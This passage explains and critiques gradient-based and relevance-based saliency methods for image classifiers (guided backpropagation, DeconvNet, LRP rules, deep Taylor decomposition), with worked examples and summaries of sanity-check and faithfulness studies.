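"Striving for Simplicity" compared the methods with and without switches by replacing the strides in a trained network with 2-by-2 max-pooling. Guided backpropagation worked equally well either way, while DeconvNet failed completely without switches. The comparison could have been unfair to DeconvNet because the network had not been trained with pooling, so the paper repeated it on a network that had. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. The results were judged by eye, and the paper notes that neither method computes a true gradient.

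### The three ReLU rules

DeconvNet's filtering and unpooling steps are the same as the gradient's backward steps for convolution and max-pooling, so the two methods differ only at ReLU, as Simonyan and colleagues showed. There, the gradient passes the backward signal only where the forward input was positive, while DeconvNet passes it only where the backward signal itself is positive.

Let s be a unit's sum in the forward pass and r the signal it receives from the layer above in the backward pass. The table applies the three rules to the first score of the small network at x = (2, 1), where the hidden units have s = (1, 3, −1) and r = (4, −1, 2).

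| Method | Signal passed back | Hidden signal after the rule | Backward map | Dot product with x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | r if s > 0, otherwise 0 | (4, −1, 0) | (3, −5) | 1 |
| DeconvNet | r if r > 0, otherwise 0 | (4, 0, 2) | (2, −2) | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | r if s > 0 and r > 0, otherwise 0 | (4, 0, 0) | (4, −4) | 4 |

The score is 1, so only the gradient satisfies the reconstruction identity. Guided backpropagation includes the first hidden unit's contribution, 4·1 = 4, but omits the second's, −1·3 = −3. DeconvNet also omits the second unit's contribution, but it includes 2·(−1) = −2 from the third unit, which is off and has no effect on the score.

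Guided backpropagation errs in a predictable direction, because dropping negative signals at a layer increases the dot product between the resulting map and the layer's input (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*). In the small network, that input is the pixels, and the dot product rises from 1 to 4.

DeconvNet's map can even have the wrong signs. The small network has no pooling, so DeconvNet gives (2, −2) for every input. At (1, 2), the second and third hidden units are on and the gradient is (−3, 1). Brightening the first pixel there lowers the score and brightening the second raises it, which is the opposite of the signs in DeconvNet's map.

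### Why the modified maps are not adjoints

The true backward pass is linear in the signal, so the map of a difference between two scores is the difference between their maps. Rectifying the signal breaks this linearity because the signal's values affect which of them are set to zero.

The margin by which the second class leads the first has the signal (1, 2, −1) − (4, −1, 2) = (−3, 3, −3) at the hidden units, and its gradient is (0, 6). Guided backpropagation keeps only the middle value of the signal and gives 3·(1, 1) = (3, 3). The margin's map can also be computed by subtracting the first class's guided map from the second's. The second class's map is (3, 1), the same as its gradient, so the difference is (3, 1) − (4, −4) = (−1, 5). The two results should agree but don't, and both incorrectly show the first pixel affecting the margin.

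The adjoint identity must hold for every u, and its left side, ⟨u, Jv⟩, is linear in u, so a map that isn't linear in u can't be the adjoint of any operator. For a single score, freezing the forward and backward gates together leaves a linear network whose gradient is the guided map. But a different score may need a different linear network, so guided maps for two classes don't necessarily describe the same function.

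In a network with one hidden layer, the guided map can be read as the evidence for a score without the evidence against it. For the negative of the first score, the hidden signal is (−4, 1, −2) and the guided map is (1, 1). Subtracting this from the first score's guided map gives the gradient, (4, −4) − (1, 1) = (3, −5).

The interpretation fails in deeper networks. When a unit in an earlier layer suppresses a later unit that lowers the score, the earlier unit indirectly raises the score. Guided backpropagation sets the signal to zero at the later unit, so it also discards this evidence in favour of the score.

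### Image recovery with random weights

If guided backpropagation does not compute the gradient, its clear pictures need another explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found one by analysing untrained networks in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They consider a network with a convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, which they count as three layers including the input. The weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation c. They prove that with enough kernels, the guided map of any class is approximately the input image, up to scale.

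The proof looks at one patch y of the image. Kernel i has the weights wᵢ, and the class score gives its output the weight Vᵢ. The patch's part of the guided map is

Σᵢ max(Vᵢ, 0) gᵢ wᵢ, where gᵢ is 1 if wᵢ · y > 0 and 0 otherwise

The forward gate gᵢ keeps only kernels that point to the same side as y. Their components perpendicular to y cancel on average, but their components along y are all positive and add up. The average of gᵢwᵢ is therefore a positive multiple of y:

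E[gᵢ wᵢ] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

The average of max(Vᵢ, 0) is also positive, c/√(2π), and independent of the kernel. So for every class, the sum approaches a positive multiple of y as the number of kernels grows. Adding the overlapping patches gives a picture of the whole image.

Eight kernels acting on two pixels are enough to show the effect. The kernels are unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, starting along the first axis, and all have the same positive output weight. At x = (2, 1), four of them are active: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Their sum is about (2.4, 1), which points in nearly the same direction as x.

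Guided backpropagation needs both the forward and the backward gate. The gradient has no backward gate, so positive and negative output weights cancel on average and leave noise. In DeconvNet, kernels from all directions contribute because there is no forward gate, and they average to zero. Nie and colleagues prove that the gradient and DeconvNet maps are both approximately Gaussian noise in the random network.

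For a real photograph, the map is closer to an image with its local differences in brightness evened out than to an exact copy. Each patch enters the sum as y/‖y‖, so a dark patch counts as much as a bright one. The last step of the proof assumes that all patches have the same length ‖y‖, but the lengths vary in practice.

Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, an error of ε needs at most about p/ε² kernels, where p is the number of weights in each kernel. For 3-by-3 kernels on a colour image, p is 27, so an error of 0.1 needs at most about 2,700 kernels. Each unit in a fully connected hidden layer has a weight for every pixel value, so the same formula gives about 15 million hidden units for a 224-by-224 colour image.

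Experiments by Nie and colleagues were consistent with this. In a convolutional network with 256 random 7-by-7 kernels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while DeconvNet and the gradient produced noise. All three methods produced noise in a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network gave a worse guided map than a convolutional network with 64 kernels. Small kernels are therefore part of the reason guided maps are so clear.

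Max-pooling lets DeconvNet recover the image too. The largest value in a window usually comes from a unit that is on, so the switches send most of the signal to such units and act roughly like forward gates. This explains why DeconvNet produced noise on Nie and colleagues' random network but a recognisable picture once they added a max-pooling layer. The match is imperfect because a unit can be on without having the largest value in its window, which may cause the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet's maps.

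For deeper random networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signal reaching the first layer is still approximately Gaussian, so the same analysis applies. Zheng and colleagues replace the Gaussian assumption with the weaker one that the kernels have no preferred direction. They note that in a deep network the modified rules make the backward signal depend on the activations, so the one-layer proof no longer applies directly. Instead, they prove that when the kernels are perpendicular and equally long, a signal proportional to the hidden activations yields a map closer to the input than a random signal does.

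Zheng and colleagues replaced the true derivative with the guided rule in VGG16, one layer at a time from the top. The map's cosine similarity to the image rose as more layers used the guided rule, and was higher with random weights than with trained ones. A map that closely resembles the image is therefore not evidence that the network has learned to recognise what the image shows.

### Trained weights and class sensitivity

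The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, whose kernels have preferred directions. Many first-layer kernels respond to edges, so a patch without an edge may activate few units and disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. Training determines which parts of the image survive, but they argue that the chosen class hardly affects which ones do.

They plotted histograms of the weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found them very similar. From this they conclude that any two units in the layer have nearly the same guided map, so every class map is a positively weighted average of nearly identical pictures. This inference is weak because two units can have the same histogram but have their large weights on different inputs, so the direct tests are better evidence.

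In one test, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. In another, they altered a picture of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

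These results show that the modified maps change little when one explains a different class, but not that the gradient highlights the right pixels for each class. Even in a network with random weights, which has learned no classes, the gradient's maps differed more between classes than the modified maps did. The panda's gradient might also have changed without a new label, as derivatives did when Smilkov and colleagues applied tiny random perturbations.

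Nie and colleagues also loaded VGG-16's trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, the guided map lost more of the background. Once all the convolutional layers were loaded, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers had trained or random weights. The fully connected layers turn the features into class scores, so a map that barely depends on their weights can reveal little about why the network scores one class above another.

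### How much depends on gates and switches

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) tested the components of these methods separately by building eight backward passes. Each pass uses or omits the forward gates, the rectification of the backward signal and the pooling switches. A pass without switches sends each value to the centre of its pooling window. Rectification was necessary to make the edges of objects visible. Forward gates made the picture considerably sharper, while switches improved it only slightly. With both forward gates and rectification, the object was still recognisable without switches.

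They then kept the gates and switches from one image and started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all units. For deep layers, the maps barely differed. Zeiler and Fergus had interpreted such maps as pictures of what a unit detects, but they had chosen images that activate the unit strongly. The resemblance among a unit's maps may therefore come mostly from the choice of images.

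Mahendran and Vedaldi report that the gradient has the same lack of selectivity, which seems to conflict with the results of Nie and colleagues. The two findings are compatible if changing the class alters many derivatives but leaves the large ones on the same object. The maps for two classes would then look alike even though the distance between them is large.

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the maps at least locate objects by using them to separate objects from the background in 4,276 photographs. They used a colour-based algorithm to turn each map into a region, as Simonyan and colleagues had in an earlier localisation test, and measured the region's overlap with the object's true outline (100% is a perfect match). With AlexNet, the gradient scored 57.1%, a version of guided backpropagation 55.6% and DeconvNet 48.3%.

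Mahendran and Vedaldi also included a control that the earlier test lacked, using the same blob as the map for every photograph. It scored 46.3%, only slightly worse than DeconvNet. The gradient and guided backpropagation did locate objects, but the sharper guided maps gave no advantage. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that the algorithm works better with a diffuse map than with one that marks only the object's boundary.

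### The parameter-randomisation test

If a map explains what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compute a map for a trained network, replace some of the weights with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image.

In the cascading version of the test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* randomises the top layer first and then continues downward until no trained weights remain. In the independent version, it randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. It applies both versions to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that it divides into 17 blocks, and to smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It compares maps by the rank correlation of their pixel values, with and without their signs, and by two measures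 of visual structure.

The gradient passed the test because it changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that DeconvNet and several relevance-based methods also fail. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradient unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

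The result for gradient × input, the pixel-by-pixel product of the gradient and the image, depended on whether the correlation took signs into account. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception were randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because the image is a factor in the product. For a handwritten digit on a background of zeros, for example, the product must be zero everywhere outside the digit.

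Adebayo and colleagues also noticed that guided maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. They show how a convolution can produce this effect by itself. Suppose a layer slides the kernel (−1, 1) along a row of pixels with values (2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5). The sums are (0, 0, 3, 0, 0), so only the third unit is on. The gradient of the summed outputs is (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0), which marks the edge. In uniform regions, neighbouring units are all on or all off, so the gradient is constant.

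A second test by the same group randomises the labels instead of the weights. They trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient changed substantially. Guided maps also changed visibly, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

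Passing the parameter-randomisation test is weak evidence in a method's favour. A program that used the weights only to generate random noise would pass, and the gradient passes partly because its values depend directly on the weights. Failure is more informative, but it doesn't prove that a map is completely independent of the network. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, for example, the map from a random VGG-16 reproduced the whole photograph, while the map from the trained one left out much of the background.

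Zheng and colleagues found another limit to what failing the randomisation test shows. When they set most of the weights in a network's top layers to zero instead of randomising them, the maps from guided backpropagation and similar methods lost much of their content. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, but they preserve the variety of directions that lets guided backpropagation recover an image.

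Zheng and colleagues suggest treating a guided map as a picture of the information that reaches the decision, rather than as a score for each pixel. To test this, they fed guided maps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier, much as Wan and Choe had done with their picture of a dog and a cat. The evidence for the original class stayed about the same for some images and changed greatly for others. The classifier had been more accurate on the original images in the first group. The maps may therefore help identify unreliable decisions, although a map is an unusual input for a classifier.

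### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images used in the test can make a good method fail. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one may do so too because nothing else is there. Similar maps for the two networks then do not show whether the method is good. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that many ImageNet photographs, with one object near the centre, cause the same problem.

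They express the objection in causal terms. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses, so it confounds the effect of the network on the map. Let S(x; M) be the map of image x for network M. To remove the confounding, they compare the trained network M_t with a random network M′ on several tasks t and average the differences:

Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(t | x)

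The original test in effect used only natural tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image from a random one. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. The trained network's guided map for an intact digit differed clearly from a random network's.

In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to classify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added, both with 99% accuracy. The guided map of each network highlighted the object that determined its output, even though both networks received the same images.

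They found the same with photographs. They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, one from a group of five classes that determined the label and one from a group of five that didn't. A network trained on these pairs was about 77% accurate. For a picture of an espresso next to a baboon, its guided map covered only the espresso. The maps of a random network, and of an ImageNet network without this extra training, covered both pictures.

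These examples refute the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, but the differences are large and they knew in advance which object mattered. The results also fit the theory of partial image recovery. A network that can do its task without the baboon can learn to suppress the baboon's features, which leaves guided backpropagation little from which to recover that part of the image.

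Low class sensitivity remains a problem. The new tasks don't test for it, because they compare different networks rather than different scores of the same network. In the espresso example, no class in the network corresponds to the baboon. A harder test would be to train one network to recognise both objects and compute a separate map for each. The results of Nie and colleagues suggest that the two guided maps would look much the same.

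## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes its signal backward through ReLU unchanged and uses a new rule for linear layers, whereas guided backpropagation changes the ReLU rule and keeps the transposes of the linear layers. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to divide a class score among the pixels. A pixel's share is positive if the pixel counts as evidence for the class and negative if it counts as evidence against it.

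Bach and colleagues applied the method to neural networks and to older kinds of image classifier. For one of the older classifiers, the maps suggested that blue sky counted as evidence for an aeroplane.

The simplest form of LRP is gradient × input. Other forms give cleaner maps, but researchers disagree about how much these maps depend on the network's decision.

### Conservation of relevance

LRP passes a quantity called relevance backward through the network. At the output, the chosen class has relevance equal to its score, and all other classes have zero. LRP then divides each unit's relevance among that unit's inputs, and an input that feeds several units receives the sum of its shares. If no relevance is gained or lost in this division, the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel relevances add up to the score. Bach and colleagues call this conservation.

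Many different relevance maps can satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues give a rule for a linear classifier that conserves relevance but gives every input's relevance the same sign as the score, even for inputs that push the score the other way. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) note in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that dividing the score equally among the pixels, or assigning all of it to the first pixel, would also conserve relevance. The meaning of a relevance map therefore depends on how each unit divides its relevance.

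### Rules for dividing relevance

Let a be the values that enter a linear layer, W its weights, z = Wa its sums and R the relevances of its outputs. The basic rule divides each unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the unit's sum. For the whole layer, this is

R_in = a ⊙ Wᵀ(R / z)

where ⊙ and / multiply and divide matching entries. The step rescales the relevances, applies the layer's transpose and multiplies by the layer's input.

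For the small network's first score, the hidden values (1, 3, 0) and the weights (4, −1, 2) give contributions of 4, −3 and 0. These are the hidden units' relevances, and they add up to the score of 1. The first hidden unit's sum is 2 from the first pixel plus −1 from the second, or 1, so it divides its relevance of 4 into 8 and −4. The second unit's sum is 2 plus 1, or 3, so it divides its relevance of −3 into −2 and −1. The map is (8 − 2, −4 − 1) = (6, −5), which also adds up to 1.

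The basic rule can produce huge shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. A unit with relevance 1 and contributions of 100 and −99.9 would pass on 1,000 and −999. The ε rule prevents this by moving each divisor away from zero by a constant ε, but it loses some relevance. The αβ rule instead divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α + β = 1. In Bach and colleagues' notation, the common setting is α = 2 and β = −1. Later papers reverse the sign of β and write this setting as α2β1.

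Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule, which assigns no relevance to negative contributions. The γ rule multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ, so it equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows.

The table gives each rule's backward step and its maps for the two scores of the small network. W⁺ and W⁻ contain only the positive and negative weights, respectively. The formulas for αβ, γ and z⁺ assume that no input is negative, which is true after a ReLU.

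| Rule | Backward step for one layer | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | a ⊙ Wᵀ(R / Wa) | (6, −5) | (6, 1) |
| ε = 1 | a ⊙ Wᵀ(R / (Wa + ε·sign(Wa))) | (1.25, −1.38) | (3.5, 0.88) |
| α = 2, β = −1 | a ⊙ [α(W⁺)ᵀ(R / W⁺a) + β(W⁻)ᵀ(R / W⁻a)] | (3.33, −2.33) | (6, 1) |
| γ = 1 | a ⊙ Vᵀ(R / Va), where V = W + γW⁺ | (1.73, −0.73) | (5.33, 1.67) |
| z⁺ | a ⊙ (W⁺)ᵀ(R / W⁺a) | (1, 0) | (5, 2) |

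The αβ row does not apply to a unit with no negative contributions, because the β term would be 0/0. Such a unit divides all its relevance among its positive contributions.

All the maps except the ε maps add up to the scores of 1 and 7, but they differ in the second pixel's contribution to the first score, which ranges from −5 to 0. The z⁺ rule assigns the whole score to the first hidden unit, because it is the only one that raises the score, and then to the first pixel. The map therefore doesn't show that the second pixel lowers the score.

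### Why the basic rule equals gradient × input

The basic rule's map, (6, −5), equals the gradient (3, −5) multiplied elementwise by the pixels (2, 1). In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) credit Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) with first noting that the basic rule and gradient times input agree in ReLU networks. They also cite Kindermans and colleagues (2016) and Ancona and colleagues (2018).

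Let a be the values in a layer, and let g be the gradient of the score with respect to a. We prove that the relevance in every layer is a ⊙ g, working backward one layer at a time. This is true at the output because the value there is the score, and the derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1.

Now suppose the claim holds for the outputs of a layer with sums z and gates m. The outputs are m ⊙ z, so if their gradient is g′, their relevance is

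R = m ⊙ z ⊙ g′

The basic rule divides this by z, which leaves m ⊙ g′, the same signal that ordinary backpropagation has after its ReLU step. Applying Wᵀ gives g, the gradient for the layer's inputs, and multiplying by those inputs gives a ⊙ g. The claim therefore holds one layer further back and, by the same argument, at every earlier layer down to the pixels. Each multiplication by a layer's values cancels against the division in the next step, so only the multiplication by the pixels remains.

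Max-pooling doesn't affect the result if the relevance goes to the position of the maximum. Biases don't affect it either, as long as z includes them, but the pixels' relevances then don't add up to the score because part of the score is assigned to the biases.

The two methods differ for smooth activation functions because gradient × input uses the derivative, while the basic rule uses the ratio of output to input. In the earlier example of tanh at an input of 2, the derivative is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48. This ratio is the unit's gate, so the basic rule multiplies the input by the frozen-gate adjoint's map. Without biases, the basic rule conserves relevance even where gradient × input does not. Bach and colleagues used tanh in one of their networks for handwritten digits, so its relevance maps were not gradient × input.

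### What multiplying by the input adds

In the small network, the gradient (3, −5) is the same for every image in the linear region. The product (6, −5), which is specific to one image, gives each pixel's contribution compared with a pixel value of zero, with all gates held fixed.

Gradient × input is zero wherever the pixel is zero, so it can miss evidence that lies in the absence of something. Bach and colleagues note that a handwritten 1 is recognisable partly because it lacks the horizontal bar at the top that would make it a 7. If the background pixels are zero, gradient × input cannot mark where the bar is missing. In their first digit experiment, they shifted the pixel values to average zero, which gave the background a nonzero value.

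The choice of zero is often arbitrary. Suppose a program records the small network's input images with 1 added to every pixel, so that (2, 1) becomes (3, 2). This would raise the hidden sums by (0, 2, 0), so we give the hidden units biases of (0, −2, 0). Every image then produces the same hidden values and scores as before, and the gradient of the first score is still (3, −5). But gradient × input changes from (6, −5) to (9, −10), which doubles the second pixel's share.

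The new shares add up to −1, and the bias supplies the other 2 points of the score. The z⁺ rule also depends on the choice of zero. Its map for the second score changes from (5, 2) to (4.6, 2.4).

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues' deep Taylor decomposition gives a theoretical argument for the z⁺ rule. Instead of comparing an image with zero, it uses a root point, a nearby input x̃ at which the function is zero. For a "building" score, this might be the same photograph with the building blurred. A first-order Taylor expansion around the root point gives

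f(x) ≈ Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p)

and each term is the relevance of one pixel.

Finding a good root point for a whole network is difficult, so Montavon and colleagues apply the expansion to one unit at a time. Consider the small network's first hidden unit, which has the weights (1, −1) and a value of 1 at the input (2, 1). Its derivatives are its weights, so the relevances depend only on the choice of root point:

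| Root point | How to choose it | Relevances | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Set all inputs to zero | (2, −1) | Basic |
| (1.5, 1.5) | Take the nearest root | (0.5, 0.5) | w² |
| (1, 1) | Shrink only the inputs with positive weights | (1, 0) | z⁺ |

The nearest root can contain negative values, which are impossible after a ReLU. Shrinking the inputs with positive weights avoids this. If each of them loses a fraction t of its value, input i has the relevance t·wᵢ⁺aᵢ. The fraction t must be large enough to bring the unit's value to zero, so these relevances have to add up to the unit's relevance R:

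t = R / Σₖ wₖ⁺aₖ

Substituting this value of t gives the z⁺ rule. For the first layer, Montavon and colleagues derive a box rule, which keeps the root point within the allowed range of pixel values.

They prove that, for a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases, the resulting maps conserve relevance and contain no negative values. To extend the rules to deeper networks without extra training, they assume that a unit's relevance is its value times a positive constant. Sixt and Landgraf object that no constant can hold for all inputs. In the small network, the ratio of relevance to value varies even within one linear region. At (2, 1), the first hidden unit has a value of 1 and a z⁺ relevance of 1 for the first score. At (2, 0), it has a value of 2 and a relevance of 6, so the ratio rises from 1 to 3 although no gate has switched.

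Sixt and Landgraf also examine the full theory without this shortcut. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the map is the gradient times the difference between the image and its root point, plus a term that depends only on the root. This is essentially gradient × input, with the input measured from the root point instead of zero, although Montavon and colleagues wanted something more stable than the gradient. If the root points move with the input, their derivatives also enter the formula. The theory restricts the choice of roots so little that they can be picked to justify any map, so it allows the z⁺ rule but gives little reason to prefer it.

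The Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf computed root points for 1,000 random inputs to a three-layer network with random weights. All four rules they tested placed some root points where the gradient differed from the gradient at the input. Some root points had the same output as the input, so comparing the two could not explain the output. These failures show that the rules do not guarantee valid root points, but because the network was untrained, the experiment does not measure how often the rules fail in trained networks.

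### How later layers lose their influence

*When Explanations Lie*, by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, found that the z⁺ rule's maps barely depend on the later layers of a network, which is a more practical problem than the rule's weak derivation.

For a given image, each z⁺ step multiplies the relevances by a matrix. Each column of the matrix contains the shares that one unit passes to its inputs, and none of these shares is negative. Suppose every layer has two units, with the shares (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Starting with all the relevance on one top unit or the other gives these results:

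| Layers passed | Starting from the first unit | Starting from the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer averages the columns of the layer below it, so the difference shrinks at every step. After five layers, the result barely depends on where the relevance started.

*When Explanations Lie* proves that a product of ever more non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, provided that the matrices settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are perpendicular. A rank-1 matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. For any vector v of relevances,

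Cv = (γᵀv) c

The result always points along c, and v affects only its size and sign. The choice of class and the weights of the later layers enter through v, so they can change the map's overall brightness and sign but not its pattern. Normalising the map for display removes the difference in brightness as well.

The pattern c still depends on the image and on the earlier layers. The gradient avoids this problem because its matrices contain negative weights, so adding their columns can produce new directions instead of averages.

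The theorem describes an infinite product, so one has to measure how close real networks come to rank 1. The paper replaces the relevances in a late layer with two random vectors, propagates both backward and computes their cosine similarity in each earlier layer. A similarity of 1 means the two signals have the same pattern. In convolutional layers, the paper computes the similarity separately at each image position. The tests used 200 images per network, with five random vectors for each.

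On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backward rules, including guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. The z⁺ rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. The α2β1 rule also converged, although it passes back some negative relevance. The more extreme α5β4 rule converged less strongly on VGG-16. Large values of α and β can prevent convergence, but they produce noisy maps.

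The basic rule did not converge, as expected, since it equals gradient × input. The other exception was DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's value with its value for a reference input. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but negative weights can turn one into the other. With this mixing removed, DeepLIFT converged too, which is strong evidence that the interaction of positive and negative relevance prevents a method from converging.

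The paper confirmed the result by comparing the map for an image's correct class with the map for a random class, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. The methods that converged scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

### Mixing rules by layer

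A common remedy is to use different rules in different parts of the network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, uses the ε rule for the fully connected layer of its tissue classifiers and the αβ rule for the convolutional layers. The ε rule keeps the class information that the z⁺ rule would lose at the top of the network, while the αβ rule gives a less noisy map than the gradient does. Sixt and Landgraf report that Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) found that maps from such a mixture of rules do change with the class.

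The remedy works only partly. *When Explanations Lie* found that the top layers of VGG-16 could brighten or dim whole regions of a mixed-rule map but not change the details within them. If the last convolutional layer has an 8-by-8 grid of positions, the layers above it can adjust little more than the brightness of each position. A mixed-rule map may therefore show which region supports a class, but the fine lines inside that region are weak evidence of what distinguishes the class from another.

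In ResNet-50, the mixture did not solve the problem. Only one fully connected layer follows the convolutions, so the ε rule applies only there. The last convolutional layers have only 7 × 7 positions, so a few successive 3 × 3 kernels are enough to spread relevance across all of them.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Many relevance rules also do badly on the parameter-randomisation test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped create LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test is a poor way to rank methods. They accept that a map should change when the weights do, but not that a bigger change means a better map.

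One of their objections is that the test favors noisy maps. It often compares maps by structural similarity, which depends on how the pixel values of two image patches vary together and is close to zero for independent noise. The noisy gradients of deep ReLU networks therefore have an advantage, whether or not they are good explanations.

The other objection is that a network with random top layers still shares much with the original. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the score cannot depend on the lake, whatever the weights above are. In networks with residual connections, part of the signal also bypasses the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a good map should have stayed partly the same.

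Strong activations also tend to remain important under random weights. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of inputs to a unit, one with much larger values than the other, and give a formula for the chance that the group with smaller values contributes more to a positive sum. If the groups are the same size and one has values at least ten times larger, that chance is at most about 3%. The same parts of an image can therefore dominate the map before and after the weights are randomised.

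These are good reasons not to expect a completely different map, but they do not explain why the z⁺ rule gives nearly identical maps for two classes of the same trained network, because that comparison does not change any weights. The cosine-similarity measure also keeps the trained weights and does not use structural similarity. Binder and colleagues' own examples use mixtures of rules, which keep more class information than the z⁺ rule alone.

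### Removing the most relevant parts

Binder and colleagues prefer tests that change the image instead of the network. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed one such test in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. It replaces regions of the image one at a time, in order of decreasing relevance, and records the score after each replacement. If the map highlights the regions that matter, the score should fall quickly.

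Samek and colleagues found that LRP did better than gradient saliency and DeconvNet on three large collections of photographs. They used the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = −1, and the ε rule with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, without tuning these values for the test. They did not compare LRP with gradient × input, so LRP's advantage could have come from multiplying by the image rather than from the way it divides relevance.

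*DeepFaith* (2025) suggests that multiplying the gradient by the input does matter. It compares explanation methods on ten measures of faithfulness, most of which involve changing the input. In one set of results for OCT scans, a kind of medical image, gradient × input had an average rank of 5.7 and the plain gradient 13.2 (lower is better).

Binder and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet images by blurring the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image. Several forms of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, so multiplying by the input does not account for all of LRP's advantage.

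Guided backpropagation also beat these methods, even though its maps barely depend on the class, so a map can do well on the test without class sensitivity. Blurring the distinctive details of the main object will probably lower the predicted class's score, whether or not the map is specific to that class. A stricter test would use an image with two objects and check whether removing the pixels relevant to one class lowers that class's score more than the other's.

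Binder and colleagues acknowledge that altered images may also be unlike anything in the training data and that the results depend on what replaces the removed parts.

*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) extends the removal test from photographs to a transformer that classifies recordings of brain activity. It evaluates maps combined over many recordings by using them to set a single order of removal for the whole test set. For gradient × input, this order was only marginally better than a random one. The result comes from one trained model and does not show that the maps of individual recordings are equally poor, but it is a reason to be cautious about averaging them.

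*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses a removal test to choose the relevance rules. It masks genes in order of relevance and selects the most faithful combination of rules for each architecture. This is more systematic than choosing the rules that give the most attractive picture, but the choice depends on the measure of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three such measures can rank explanations differently, and describes how measures differ in the comparisons they make, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results.

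### A benchmark with known objects

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, test maps on computer-generated scenes where they know which object matters, so they don't need to alter images. Each scene contains 3 to 10 simple shapes on a plain grey surface, and the network answers questions about them, such as what colour an object is. The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 questions of all types. For each question, a mask marks the pixels of the relevant objects.

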